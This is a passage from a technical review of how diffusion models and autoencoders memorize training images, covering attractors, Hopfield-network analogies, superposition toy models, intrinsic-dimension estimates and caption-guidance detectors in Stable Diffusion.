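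The guarantee weakens well before that limit. Among $n$ images of length 1, the average inner product between two different images can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is −0.25 for 5 images but only about −0.001 for 1,000. The theorem's error term is small only if the images are clearly separated relative to the noise. Zhang and colleagues chose their 5 faces because they were clearly separated, so their experiment doesn't test this assumption.

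They reply that separability mainly simplifies the proof. When they trained the network on a few overlapping images, it learned a processed version of the data, roughly a set of perpendicular directions that together span the images. The 10,000 faces weren't separable either, and the network trained on them still generated new faces and had balanced codes.

This is a good answer to the worry that memorization itself depends on the assumption, but it doesn't show that each image would still have its own column. If the columns are perpendicular directions that overlapping images share, rebuilding one image takes several columns, and deleting a column can damage several images. So even in a network with one hidden layer, whether a memorized image is stored in one place probably depends on how much it resembles the others.

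### Why training usually stops short

A network large enough to memorize its training data also needs enough training time to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small grayscale faces from CelebA. They counted a generated face as memorized if it was more than three times closer to its nearest training face than to the second nearest. In networks with about 4 million weights, image quality leveled off after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared only after about 300 steps per training face, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. With 32,768 faces, the network had barely begun to overfit after 11 million steps.

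Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed memorization in proportion to their size, even when each network trained on its whole set at every step. After a given number of steps, every network had seen each of its examples equally often, so the delay can't be explained by networks seeing each face less often when there are more of them.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. A diffusion model's score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image, equals $(D_\sigma(y)-y)/\sigma^2$. The exact score of a finite training set has a smooth part, which would be largely the same for another sample of faces, and a jagged part specific to those training images. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first.

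Bonnaire and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer and Gaussian data. The loss is then quadratic in the trained weights, so the network takes a time of about $1/c$ to learn a direction in weight space with curvature $c$. When the network has many more hidden units than there are examples, and many more examples than dimensions, the curvatures fall into two groups. The large curvatures don't depend on the number of examples, and learning along those directions also improves the network on new data. Overfitting happens along the directions with small curvature, and takes a time proportional to the number of examples. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) extends the argument to other architectures by measuring how changes in a network's weights affect its outputs.

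Models sometimes memorize their training data before they can learn the general pattern. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) describes models trained on data that follow rules of varying complexity. Memorization began after a similar number of training steps whatever the rule, so with 2,048 examples the models memorized before they could learn one of the harder rules. With about 4,000 examples, they learned it. Larger models memorized sooner, as in the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues.

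*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls early stopping a convincing explanation of why practical models don't memorize strongly. It adds that the memorizing minimum is usually sharp, which keeps training with a large learning rate from settling into it. In the face experiments, copying began after about 300 steps per face in the training set, with 512 faces per step, so the network had trained on each face about 150,000 times by then. Large text-to-image models make far fewer passes over their data, so by that standard Stable Diffusion shouldn't have memorized anything. Its copies need a further explanation, most likely duplicates and captions. The comparison is rough because Bonnaire and colleagues trained the face networks using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In their tests on synthetic data, Adam, the more common optimizer, went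 through both stages in far fewer steps.

A network can also produce convincing images before it learns the fine details of the data. Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, assume that realistic images lie on a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. At low noise, a rough score can move a noisy image to the nearest point on this surface without revealing where on it the training images lie. With $N$ examples on a $k$-dimensional surface, the gaps between examples are about $N^{-1/k}$ wide. Shen and colleagues prove that a model with only a rough score at low noise can cover the surface down to a scale of about $N^{-\beta/(4k)}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the surface is. With a million examples, $k = 10$ and $\beta = 8$, these scales are 0.25 and 0.06, ignoring constants and logarithms.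 The second scale is smaller than the first only if $\beta$ is greater than 4, in which case the model fills in regions between the examples.

The theorem concerns only how accurate the score has to be. Shen and colleagues rely on training curves as evidence for what the model learns first. In these curves, the generated samples quickly approach the surface while the share of copies stays low.

The transition to copying can also be gradual. In *Losing dimensions*, Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on subsets of five image collections and estimated the number of independent directions in which the output could vary. This number fell smoothly as the training set shrank from about 10,000 images to 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets. In their theory, variation disappears first in the directions where it was largest. A model could therefore memorize some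 aspects of its training images while still varying others, which resembles template memorization.

### Generation as recall from memory

A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, stores patterns as low points in an energy landscape. Given a damaged pattern, it moves downhill until it reaches a stored one. Ambrogioni (2023), in *In search of dispersed memories*, showed that diffusion models trained on a finite set of patterns have the same landscape at low noise as modern Hopfield networks have at low temperature. In the notation used here, the energy that Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, derive is

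$$E_\sigma(y) = -2\sigma^2\log\sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|y-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The downhill direction from $y$ points toward $D_\sigma(y)$, so this is another form of the weighted average. The training images are the memories, and generating an image means trying to recall one of them.

The comparison leads to a new prediction that diffusion models, like overloaded Hopfield networks, develop spurious states, which are low points that don't match any stored pattern. The attractor at 0 in the two-point example is a spurious state. Pham and colleagues looked for such states by training diffusion models on 38 different amounts of data from each of four image collections. They then generated four times as many images from each model as it had trained on. They classified an output as memorized if it matched a training image, as spurious if it matched only other outputs, and as new if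 it matched neither.

As the training set grew, the output changed from mostly memorized images to mostly new ones, with spurious images peaking at intermediate sizes. One model repeatedly generated the same shirt with a single sleeve, although the shirts in its training data had two sleeves or none, so repetition in a model's output does not prove copying.

This framework also helps reconcile two findings about which examples a model memorizes. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that models trained without duplicates reproduce common kinds of example earlier in training than rare ones. But according to López Amado and colleagues, isolated examples keep their own attractors especially well. Both can be true, because a rare example may have an attractor that generation seldom reaches. Sampling would then miss that example, which is one more reason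 to treat the number of extracted examples as a lower bound.

The equivalence with Hopfield networks is exact only for a network that has learned the training set perfectly. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to show that spurious states also occur in ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues object that the memory analogy can understate how much the network contributes to generalization. The theory also describes a memory as a low-energy point in the space of images, which doesn't show which weights create it. Small autoencoders can also develop attractors at their training images, and their weights are easier to study.

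### How low loss and guidance produce a copy

Captions make the original puzzle harder. If a caption occurs with only one training image, the best possible denoiser returns that image for that caption at every noise level, because there is no other candidate. Stable Diffusion does this for only a small number of captions. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) traces how a low loss on one caption-image pair leads to a copy.

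Let $x^*$ be the compressed training image, $\hat\epsilon_c$ the denoiser's noise prediction with the caption, and $\hat x_c$ the equivalent prediction of the clean image. When the input is a noisy version of $x^*$, the errors of the two predictions satisfy

$$\|\hat x_c - x^*\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_c\|^2.$$

The last factor is the training loss. If the expected loss is at most $\ell$, the probability that the predicted image is farther than $r$ from $x^*$ is at most $\sigma^2\ell/r^2$. A low enough loss therefore makes the denoiser reproduce $x^*$ in a single step, even at the highest noise level.

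"Sufficiently low" is a demanding condition. At the start of generation in Stable Diffusion, $\bar\alpha_t$ is roughly 0.005, so $\sigma^2$ is about 200. The input is nearly all noise, so a denoiser that returned the input unchanged as its noise prediction would have a loss of only about 0.5% of the image's squared length. Its predicted image, however, would be almost blank. To predict the image with an error below 10% of the image's length, the denoiser needs a loss about a hundred times lower.

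Generation also starts from pure noise, which contains no information about $x^*$. Kim and colleagues add a correction for this that vanishes as $\bar\alpha_t$ approaches zero. But for a compressed image of 16,384 numbers with a typical size of 1, the correction is about 4.5 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.005$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so adding 4.5 makes the bound uninformative, and the argument for Stable Diffusion depends on measurements.

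The rest of the derivation concerns guidance. Without the caption, the denoiser can't tell which image to produce at the first step, so the best prediction is close to the average training image $\mu$. Guidance with strength $s$ then gives approximately

$$\mu + s\,(x^*-\mu).$$

At $s = 7.5$, a value that is 0.2 above average in the training image is 1.5 above average in the guided prediction. This exaggerated image enters the next noisy input, which the denoiser processes both with and without the caption, so the caption also influences the prediction made without it. Both predictions have to converge on $x^*$ by the last step, because even if the prediction with the caption is exact, the finished image has 6.5 times the error of the prediction without it.

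Kim and colleagues measured these quantities on the 446 of the usual 500 prompts for which they could obtain the training image. They generated 20 images per prompt and called a prompt memorized if at least one image scored above 0.7 on SSCD. This gave 135 memorized prompts and 311 "normal" ones. For the memorized prompts, the first prediction with the caption was closer to the training image, and the guided prediction was closer to the exaggerated version. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a third model gave similar results. However, the comparison group is not very clean, because Webster had classified 345 of the 446 prompts as some form of copying, so at least 210 of the "normal" prompts involve templates or copies of other images.

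The derivation explains why Wen and colleagues' detector works. The detector measures the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, which is large when only the prediction with the prompt recovers the training image. A small difference is ambiguous, because the predictions agree when both recover the image and also when neither does. The derivation doesn't explain why training drives the loss so low for these particular pairs.

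### Deep networks, captions and language models

The theorems about weights cover two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large network behaves like their small one near any given image, so it could memorize in some regions and generalize in others. Even if so, this wouldn't tell us which layers hold a memorized image. Architecture can also rule out the memorizing solution. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), purely convolutional networks can't learn the exact score, because they apply the same local rule everywhere in the image. A formula that includes this restriction accurately predicts their outputs, which are mosaics of patches from different training images. The formula doesn't directly apply to Stable Diffusion, which also has attention layers that can combine information from distant parts of an image.

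The theory of captions is similarly narrow. López Amado and colleagues show that for the exact denoiser, a caption only changes the weights of the training images, much as extra copies would. This doesn't predict how a trained model will respond to a paraphrase, because that depends on the text encoder and the cross-attention layers. Kim and colleagues' derivation considers a caption together with its own image, so it doesn't cover the 30 of their prompts where Webster found that the model copies a different training image.

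Language models present the same puzzle. A model achieves the lowest possible training loss by predicting each next token with the frequency at which it followed the same preceding text in the training data. After any opening that occurs only once, such a model would reproduce the rest of the document. The proofs above don't carry over directly, however, because next-token prediction involves no noise level and no average over images. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) applies the associative-memory account to models that generate text by denoising. Most large language models instead generate text one token at a time, and what researchers know about memorization in them comes mainly from experiments.

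## Small models trained on known data: what gets stored and how it looks inside

When researchers choose the training set themselves, they can compare any of the model's outputs with all the data it learned from. The models in these studies are much smaller than Stable Diffusion, and their training sets range from a single image to a few tens of thousands. Some of these models have clearly stored complete images. Researchers disagree more about which examples a model stores first and which it keeps longest.

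### Recovering training images by iteration

An autoencoder can rebuild its training images perfectly without storing them. The identity function, for example, has zero training loss because it returns every input unchanged, but it contains no information about the training images. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020) therefore use a stricter test and check whether the training images can be recovered from the trained network.

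In one experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder with 10 layers of 1,024 units on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, at 64 × 64 pixels, until the reconstruction error was below $10^{-8}$. They then damaged a training image, for example by covering part of it with a colored square, ran it through the network, and repeatedly fed the output back in as the next input. In most cases the output converged to within $10^{-7}$ of the original image. Even when half of the picture was corrupted, the network recovered images far more often than chance. In some failures it converged to a different training image with similar content.

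To see why this works, write $f$ for the network's map from image to image and $x^*$ for a training image, so that $f(x^*) = x^*$. If the input is off by a small error $\delta$, then

$$f(x^* + \delta) \approx x^* + J\delta,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x^*$. If every eigenvalue of $J$ is below 1 in absolute value, repeated passes shrink the error to nothing, and $x^*$ is an attractor. With a largest eigenvalue of 0.5, ten passes reduce the error roughly a thousandfold. For the identity function every eigenvalue is exactly 1, so the damage remains. Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked the eigenvalues at all 500 images and found that every image was an attractor.

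They also looked for attractors that weren't training images, starting from 40,000 other ImageNet photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found none. Some of their other networks had these spurious attractors, which are like the spurious states that Pham and colleagues found in diffusion models.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that infinitely many settings of the weights can reproduce an example exactly without making it an attractor, so the attractors must come from how training selects among solutions. Deeper networks also stored more examples. When they trained networks with 512 units per layer on 100 handwritten digits, a network with 6 hidden layers stored 12 digits as attractors and one with 31 stored 99. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, analyze extremely wide two-layer networks trained on several examples.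 The examples become attractors if their vectors are long enough, but not if the vectors are short, because an eigenvalue of 1 remains.

For a single training image $x$ of length 1, Radhakrishnan and colleagues work out the trained weights. Their network is $f(z) = W_1\phi(W_2z)$, with $k$ hidden units and a nonlinear function $\phi$, and training leads to

$$W_1 = xu^\top,\qquad W_2 = vx^\top,\qquad u_i\,\phi(v_i) = \frac1k.$$

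The incoming and outgoing weights of every hidden unit are thus multiples of the image, so we could read the image off any unit. Each unit also contributes an equal share of the output, so deleting one of 1,000 units would only make the picture 0.1% dimmer. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, deleting one column from each weight matrix erases one image. The single-image proof assumes that the weights start out as multiples of $x$, which is artificial. But gradient descent changes the incoming weights only along $x$ wherever they start, so small random starting weights should lead to something similar.

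### The latent vector field

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, apply the same idea to an autoencoder's codes. They decode a code $z$ into an image with the decoder $D$, encode that image with the encoder $E$, and repeat:

$$z_{t+1} = f(z_t) = E(D(z_t)).$$

The latent vector field assigns to each code $z$ the step $f(z) - z$ that one round trip produces. At an attractor this step is zero, and nearby codes move toward the attractor. The eigenvalue condition is the same as before, but uses the Jacobian of this new $f$. Common training practices such as weight decay, adding noise to the inputs and using a narrow bottleneck make the map contract distances, which encourages attractors.

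Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on small photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with bottlenecks of 2 to 512 numbers. They started from the codes of training images, iterated until the codes stopped changing, and decoded the results. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each result and its closest training image, which they call the memorization coefficient. The coefficient was high for bottlenecks of 2 to 16 numbers, which also gave the largest errors on new images, and lower for wide bottlenecks. They conclude that the narrow networks memorize and the wide ones generalize.

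### Stored example or prototype?

The narrow networks' attractors are probably prototypes, or typical images that stand for many similar ones, rather than memorized training images. Fumero and colleagues report that these networks underfit, meaning that they don't reconstruct even their training images well, so they are unlikely to have stored those images.

A prototype can easily have a high memorization coefficient. Suppose every image in a group is a shared average $\mu$ plus a perpendicular variation whose squared length is a tenth of that of $\mu$. The cosine similarity between $\mu$ and each image is then $1/\sqrt{1.1}$, or about 0.95, although $\mu$ isn't one of the images. An autoencoder trained on digits had only one attractor at the start of training. Its coefficient was high in the first epochs and fell as it improved on new images. In the diffusion models of Bonnaire and colleagues,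 by contrast, copies appeared late in training, after the models could already generate new faces.

Fumero and colleagues also use the word "prototype" in a bound on reconstruction error. If $\Pi(z)$ is the attractor nearest to the code $z$, and the decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x - D(E(x))\| \le \|x - D(\Pi(E(x)))\| + L\,\|E(x) - \Pi(E(x))\|.$$

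(They state it with squared terms, which strictly requires a factor of 2 on the right.) The first term measures how well the nearest attractor represents the image, and the second measures how far away that attractor is. If the attractors are exactly the training images, both terms are zero for those images but may be large for new ones. This is only an upper limit, and a network can do much better. In one of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' networks, a single pass returned new digits almost unchanged, but repeated passes turned them into training digits.

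Precision helps to distinguish a stored copy from a prototype that averages several images. The 500 ImageNet attractors matched individual photographs to within $10^{-7}$, which no average of several photographs would do. Retraining without a particular image would be another good test, because it should remove a stored copy but barely move a prototype. Fumero and colleagues instead trained on smaller subsets and found higher coefficients. We would expect this from storage, but also from averaging, because an average of fewer images is closer to each of them.

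*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) examines attractors, the results that diffusion models settle on when researchers repeatedly add some noise to an image and remove it again. Many of these attractors are just blocks of saturated color or stripes, so the paper measures memorization separately.

### Probing Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without data

Fumero and colleagues also looked for attractors in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, without using any images. They drew 4,096 random codes, one for each dimension of the latent space at the image size they used, and iterated each until it reached an attractor. To test whether these attractors contained useful information, they took 500 images from each of six collections, including satellite and medical images, and approximated each image's code as a weighted sum of a few attractors chosen by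 a greedy algorithm. For any given number of attractors, the reconstructions were better than those from the same number of random perpendicular directions.

So the autoencoder's weights contain general information about images, and iteration can extract some of it. But random directions are a weak baseline, because natural images have smooth areas and edges that random noise lacks. A standard set of wave patterns, like the one used in JPEG compression, would probably outperform them too. When Fumero and colleagues decoded the attractors, they saw textures and geometric patterns with no recognizable content, so the experiment recovered no training images. It also didn't involve the denoiser.

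### When each example gets its own direction

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied storage in a much simpler model. Earlier work at Anthropic had shown how small networks fit many concepts into few dimensions, but those networks trained on endless new data and so had nothing to memorize. Henighan and colleagues limited the training set to $T$ examples.

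Each example was a list of 10,000 features, of which about 10 were active, scaled to length 1. The network compressed the list to two numbers and tried to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

With few training examples, the directions for individual features looked scattered. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the hidden vector $h$ for each example, the vectors formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With about 5,000 examples or more, the directions for five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, the model largely ignored the other features, and individual examples no longer had their own directions. At dataset sizes in between, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and the error on new data temporarily rose.

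A simple case shows how two numbers can be enough to store many examples. Suppose no two examples share an active feature and their hidden vectors have length $r$. When the input is one example, $W^\top h$ contains that example multiplied by $r^2$, along with its neighbors on the polygon multiplied by $r^2\cos(2\pi/T)$. A negative bias can cancel the neighbors, and what remains of the correct example has the right size if

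$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}.$$

For 5 examples $r$ is 1.2, and for 30 it is 6.8. In principle the model could store any number of examples this way, but storing more requires longer vectors and finer precision. In the experiments, the vectors stopped growing at about 30 examples.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that the model's switch to features depended on how often each feature occurred, and came after roughly 10 occurrences. A stronger penalty on large weights didn't make it switch sooner. For features active 0.1% of the time, 10 occurrences take about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 in the original experiment and the 20,000 in Jermyn's replication.

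Jermyn also trained the model on 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The model kept four general features and gave the repeated example its own direction in place of the fifth. Two or three repetitions did not have this effect. This toy experiment is the closest of the group to Stable Diffusion's memorization of a photograph, because the same network represents one duplicated example individually and the rest through general features.

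Henighan and colleagues expected their account to be too simple and left open whether it applies to real models. They also chose conditions that make the effect as strong as possible. Their examples rarely shared features, so they were nearly perpendicular, whereas most passages of English share many words and much of their grammar.

### Are unusual or typical examples memorized first?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which training examples diffusion models tend to memorize. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, conclude that the models are most likely to memorize isolated examples. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* concludes that they first memorize examples made of common parts.

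Merger and Goldt start from the exact denoiser, which averages over nearby training images. Their theory depends on the expected number of training images within a certain distance of a given point, which is the size of the training set times the probability $p$ that a random image falls within that distance. If $p$ is 1 in 50,000, a set of 1,000 images has on average 0.02 images there, and any image that does fall there will dominate the average around it. A set of a million would have 20, and the model could blend them. They prove that this produces a sharp local boundary between copying and generalization as the number of dimensions grows.

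To test this, they trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and of CelebA. They measured an image's isolation by its average squared distance to its 10 nearest neighbors in the training set. They generated 4,000 images from each model and matched each one to the closest training image. They counted copies with the same three-to-one distance test as Bonnaire and colleagues. Copying increased with isolation, although more gradually than the theory predicted. As the training set grew, copies disappeared from the dense regions first. Images of trucks and cars, which vary a lot, were copied more than images of ships and airplanes, which often share a blue background.

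The other study uses artificial strings of 16 symbols from a grammar in which some rules are more common than others. The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings out of 6.4 billion possible ones. At each checkpoint during training, the researchers generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings had appeared for the first time. In the main experiment, chance alone would produce less than one match per checkpoint. Strings built with common rules tended to appear earlier. But when only the top level of the grammar had uneven probabilities, the order no longer depended on how common a string was.

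The researchers found the same order with 10,000 faces from CelebA, whose rarity they estimated from 38 labeled attributes such as baldness. The trend was less regular with 1,000 faces.

| | Merger and Goldt | *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Small photographs and faces | Artificial strings and faces |
| What makes an example unusual | Few similar images, measured by pixels | Uncommon rules or attributes |
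| What changes | Size of the training set | Length of training |
| Measure | Share of copies among the outputs closest to an example | First time a copy appears |
| Result | Isolated examples stay memorized longest | Common examples appear first |

The difference between the measures could explain both results. Suppose a model generates a face close to a typical training face once in 1,000 attempts and a face close to an unusual one once in 20,000. Early in training, 3% of the outputs near the typical face are copies, compared with 9% near the unusual one. In 50,000 attempts, we would expect 1.5 copies of the typical face and about 0.2 of the unusual one. A copy of the typical face will probably appear first, even though the unusual face has the higher copying rate.

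Hats in CelebA provide some support for this explanation. Only about 5% of the faces have one. Merger and Goldt found that these images were more isolated and had a higher rate of copying, but that the model generated fewer copies of them in total.

The two studies can therefore both be right, but each has a weakness. Merger and Goldt's copying test is easier to pass in sparse regions. An output at distance 1 from its source counts as a copy if the second-closest image is at distance 6, but not if that image is at distance 2.5. They repeated the analysis with real photographs the model hadn't trained on and found almost no effect of isolation, so isolation alone doesn't make unrelated pictures look like copies. Imperfect copies may still pass more easily when the source is isolated. They also trained every model for a million steps, so a model with 20,000 images trained on each one a twentieth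 as often as a model with 1,000. This complicates comparisons between training sets, though not between images in the same set.

The other study used the same copying test for its faces. If faces with rare attributes also have more distant neighbors, the test should have favored them, which makes the opposite result more convincing. But when a copy first appears depends on both how well the model stored the example and how often generation reaches it. Starting generation from a noisy version of each training image, instead of from pure noise, would help separate these two factors. Applying both definitions of rarity to the same models would also help, because a face with common attributes can still have unusual lighting and few close neighbors.

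The strings also show that removing duplicates isn't enough to prevent memorization. The training strings were all different, but they shared parts, and the models began to copy those parts before they copied whole strings. To measure this, the researchers compared the share of generated half-strings that occur in the training set with the share $f$ that a fair sampler would produce. If the observed share is $p$, the estimated rate of copying is

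$$\lambda = \frac{p-f}{1-f}.$$

For example, if the training set contains 20% of all valid half-strings and 60% of the half-strings the model generates appear in that set, $\lambda$ is 0.5. Around the start of this transition, the models for both strings and faces also overproduced the most common features. A test that looks only for complete copies would miss this stage.

### What carries over to large models

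The biggest difference between these small models and large ones is the number of weights per training example. The ImageNet autoencoder has about 34 million weights for 500 images, or nearly 70,000 per image, while each image is only 12,288 numbers. Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 860 million weights and trained on two billion images, which is less than half a weight per image, so it can't have stored more than a small fraction of its training set in comparable detail. A network that stores everything is therefore poor evidence of how common memorization is in Stable Diffusion, and may be poor evidence of how a few memorized images share weights with general knowledge. These small image models also generate without captions, so studying them can't explain how a particular prompt leads to a particular picture.

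The attractor test also works on a large model. López Amado and colleagues covered part of a memorized image with a gray square, encoded the result, and repeatedly applied Stable Diffusion v1.4's denoiser at a fixed noise level, using the image's own caption. The missing part returned, much as it did in the ImageNet autoencoder. At a higher noise level, the same starting image drifted away from the memorized one. Like the Hopfield analogy, this result doesn't identify the weights responsible.

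Full generation runs need a different procedure. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that replacing an image entirely with noise erases it, so each repetition starts from scratch. Adding only part of the noise preserves some of the image. In the paper's experiments, moderate noise led to memorized logos and web templates, and more noise led to more detailed memorized pictures.

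There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. Fumero and colleagues repeatedly fed the final-layer activations of two small language models back into the models, and the activations stayed within bounds. They didn't examine whether any attractors corresponded to training text. The study of strings used a model that generates by denoising, and it is still unknown whether models that predict one token at a time also memorize common examples first.

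## Measurements on finished image models: geometry and activations around memorized images

Retraining a model the size of Stable Diffusion with and without a particular photograph would cost too much to do routinely. Researchers instead compare memorized and ordinary images in the finished model, without changing its weights. Some measure how freely the model could vary an image, and others examine the model's activations as it processes the image.

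### Counting the ways an image can vary

*A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) explains memorization using local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an image can change and still be the same kind of image. In a portrait, for example, the head can turn or the light can soften. Each independent constraint on an image of $d$ numbers removes one direction of change, so an image under $\ell$ constraints has dimension $d-\ell$. In verbatim memorization, where the model can produce only one exact photograph, the dimension at that photograph is 0. In template memorization, where the model might always draw the same room but vary the color of the carpet, the dimension is small but above 0.

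Achilli and colleagues tracked this dimension at a single fixed point as they shrank the training set. Ross and colleagues estimate it separately for each image, using the score. At low noise, the score at a slightly noisy image points straight back toward the surface of images the model can produce. One method adds noise to an image many times, collects the scores, and counts how many independent directions they span. Those directions are the fixed ones, and the rest are free. The method needs about $4d$ noisy copies per image, which for Stable Diffusion's compressed images would mean 65,536 runs of the denoiser. For that model Ross and colleagues use a cheaper estimator called FLIPD. In the notation used earlier, it is

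$$\mathrm{FLIPD}(x) = d + \sigma^2\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla s_\sigma(x) + \|s_\sigma(x)\|^2\right),$$

where $s_\sigma$ is the score at noise level $\sigma$, and the trace adds up how fast each component of the score changes along its own axis.

A Gaussian distribution shows why this counts directions. If the data have variance $v_i$ in direction $i$, the formula evaluated at the center of the distribution reduces to

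$$\sum_i \frac{v_i}{v_i+\sigma^2}.$$

A direction that varies much more than the noise adds nearly 1 to the estimated dimension, and a fixed direction adds 0. With $\sigma = 0.1$, two directions of variance 1 and two fixed directions give an estimate of 1.98. In Stable Diffusion, some estimates are negative, which is impossible for a real dimension, so Ross and colleagues use only FLIPD's ranking of images.

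### Overfitting or faithful learning?

A low dimension can have two causes. In overfitting-driven memorization, the model allows fewer changes to an image than the true distribution does. In data-driven memorization, the true distribution allows few changes, and the model has learned it correctly. Ross and colleagues give the example of a prompt for Hokusai's "The Great Wave off Kanagawa". Only one picture fits that title, so even a perfect model would reproduce it. Adding a caption can never raise the dimension, because it is a further constraint.

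They demonstrate both kinds with 100 training points in a plane. Some points lie on a circle, which is one-dimensional, and the others are exact repeats of the circle's center. By chance, one point on the circle had no close neighbors. The trained diffusion model produced near-copies of this point, and the estimated dimension there was about 0 instead of the true value of 1. The model also reproduced the center, where an estimate of 0 is correct.

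Comparing a model's performance on training data and new data can reveal overfitting, but it would miss data-driven memorization, because the model hasn't made an error. More data or a better network could reduce overfitting, but addressing data-driven memorization means changing the data itself.

Researchers disagree about whether copying duplicated photographs counts as data-driven memorization. Ross and colleagues count it, because they prove that exact duplicates turn up in a random sample only at points where the true distribution has dimension 0. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, exclude it because they attribute the repetition to how people sampled the data, not to the images themselves. The answer depends on what the model is supposed to learn, though removing duplicates helps regardless. A photograph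 that appears on thousands of pages really is that common if the target is the web as it is, but learning to repeat it is a mistake if the target is the variety of pictures people might want.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and Stable Diffusion

Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images each from a diffusion model and a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. They paired each image with its closest training image, inspected the best matches by eye, and labeled the generated images in those pairs as exact copies, partial copies or not memorized. The models' estimated dimension was generally lower for the memorized images.

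Ross and colleagues estimated the dimension of the data itself from how much the 100 training images nearest each example varied. Exactly copied images had unusually low values on this measure too, so they attribute exact copying in both models to the data. The GAN's dimension was low around its partial copies, but the nearby training images varied about as much as elsewhere, which points to overfitting.

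The main problem with these tests is that simple images also score low. An object on a plain background has few details that could change, whether or not the model memorized it. The GAN images with the lowest estimated dimension were the simplest ones, not necessarily the memorized ones. Ross and colleagues partly corrected for this by dividing each estimate by the size of the image after PNG compression, a rough measure of its complexity. This separated memorized from ordinary images slightly better. The result for the diffusion model may also slightly overstate the separation, because the team chose the noise level by checking how well the estimates tracked memorization in 1,000 of that model's images.

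A test on Stable Diffusion v1.5 compared 86 training images that Webster had identified as exact copies with 2,000 other images from the LAION training collection, 2,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and 251 cartoon monsters from the game Tuxemon. The memorized images had relatively low estimated dimensions, both with and without their captions. Simplicity doesn't seem to explain this result, since the cartoon monsters compressed to smaller files than the memorized images but had consistently higher estimated dimensions.

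No method for estimating the dimension of the data works at this scale, so the Stable Diffusion test can't separate overfitting from faithful learning of duplicates. But if the denoiser responds differently to a memorized photograph even without its caption, as the result without captions suggests, the trace of memorization probably isn't confined to the link between caption and image.

When Ross and colleagues adjusted prompt embeddings to raise the dimension, the images became less like the originals but often filled with chaotic texture. Rewording the prompts worked better. They used the gradient of a dimension-based measure to find the words most responsible for a low dimension, and had GPT-4 replace some of them. For a given loss of agreement with the prompt, this reduced copying more than replacing random words did. Choosing words with Wen and colleagues' older measure worked equally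 well, so the dimension-based measure helped explain the copying but didn't reduce it further.

### Why the gap between two predictions works so well

Wen and colleagues' measure also gave the clearest separation between memorized and ordinary images in the Stable Diffusion test. In its full form, it averages the gap between the noise predictions with and without the prompt over all $T$ generation steps:

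$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\right\|_2.$$

Wen and colleagues proposed it because memorized images seem to depend unusually strongly on their captions. Later papers explain it in terms of geometry.

Ross and colleagues interpret a large gap between the two predictions as a sign of low dimension. When noise moves an image off the surface of possible outputs, the score points back along every fixed direction, and each such direction adds about $1/\sigma^2$ to the score's squared length. A longer score therefore means fewer free directions. In a comparison of 20 memorized and 20 ordinary images, those with larger gaps also had longer guided scores.

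According to Kim and Lee, *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (Jeon, Kim and No, 2025) instead interprets the gap as a difference in sharpness. In a landscape whose height is an image's log-probability, a memorized image sits on a narrow peak, where even a small change makes the image much less probable. In this interpretation, the gap measures how much sharper the peak is with the prompt than without it.

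Dimension and sharpness are closely related because sharpness is the curvature of the log-probability, and the dimension estimate FLIPD includes the negative sum of the curvatures over all pixels. Kim and Lee point out that a single total can't show which part of an image the model copied. They illustrate this with a four-pixel image that has two free directions and a little noise.

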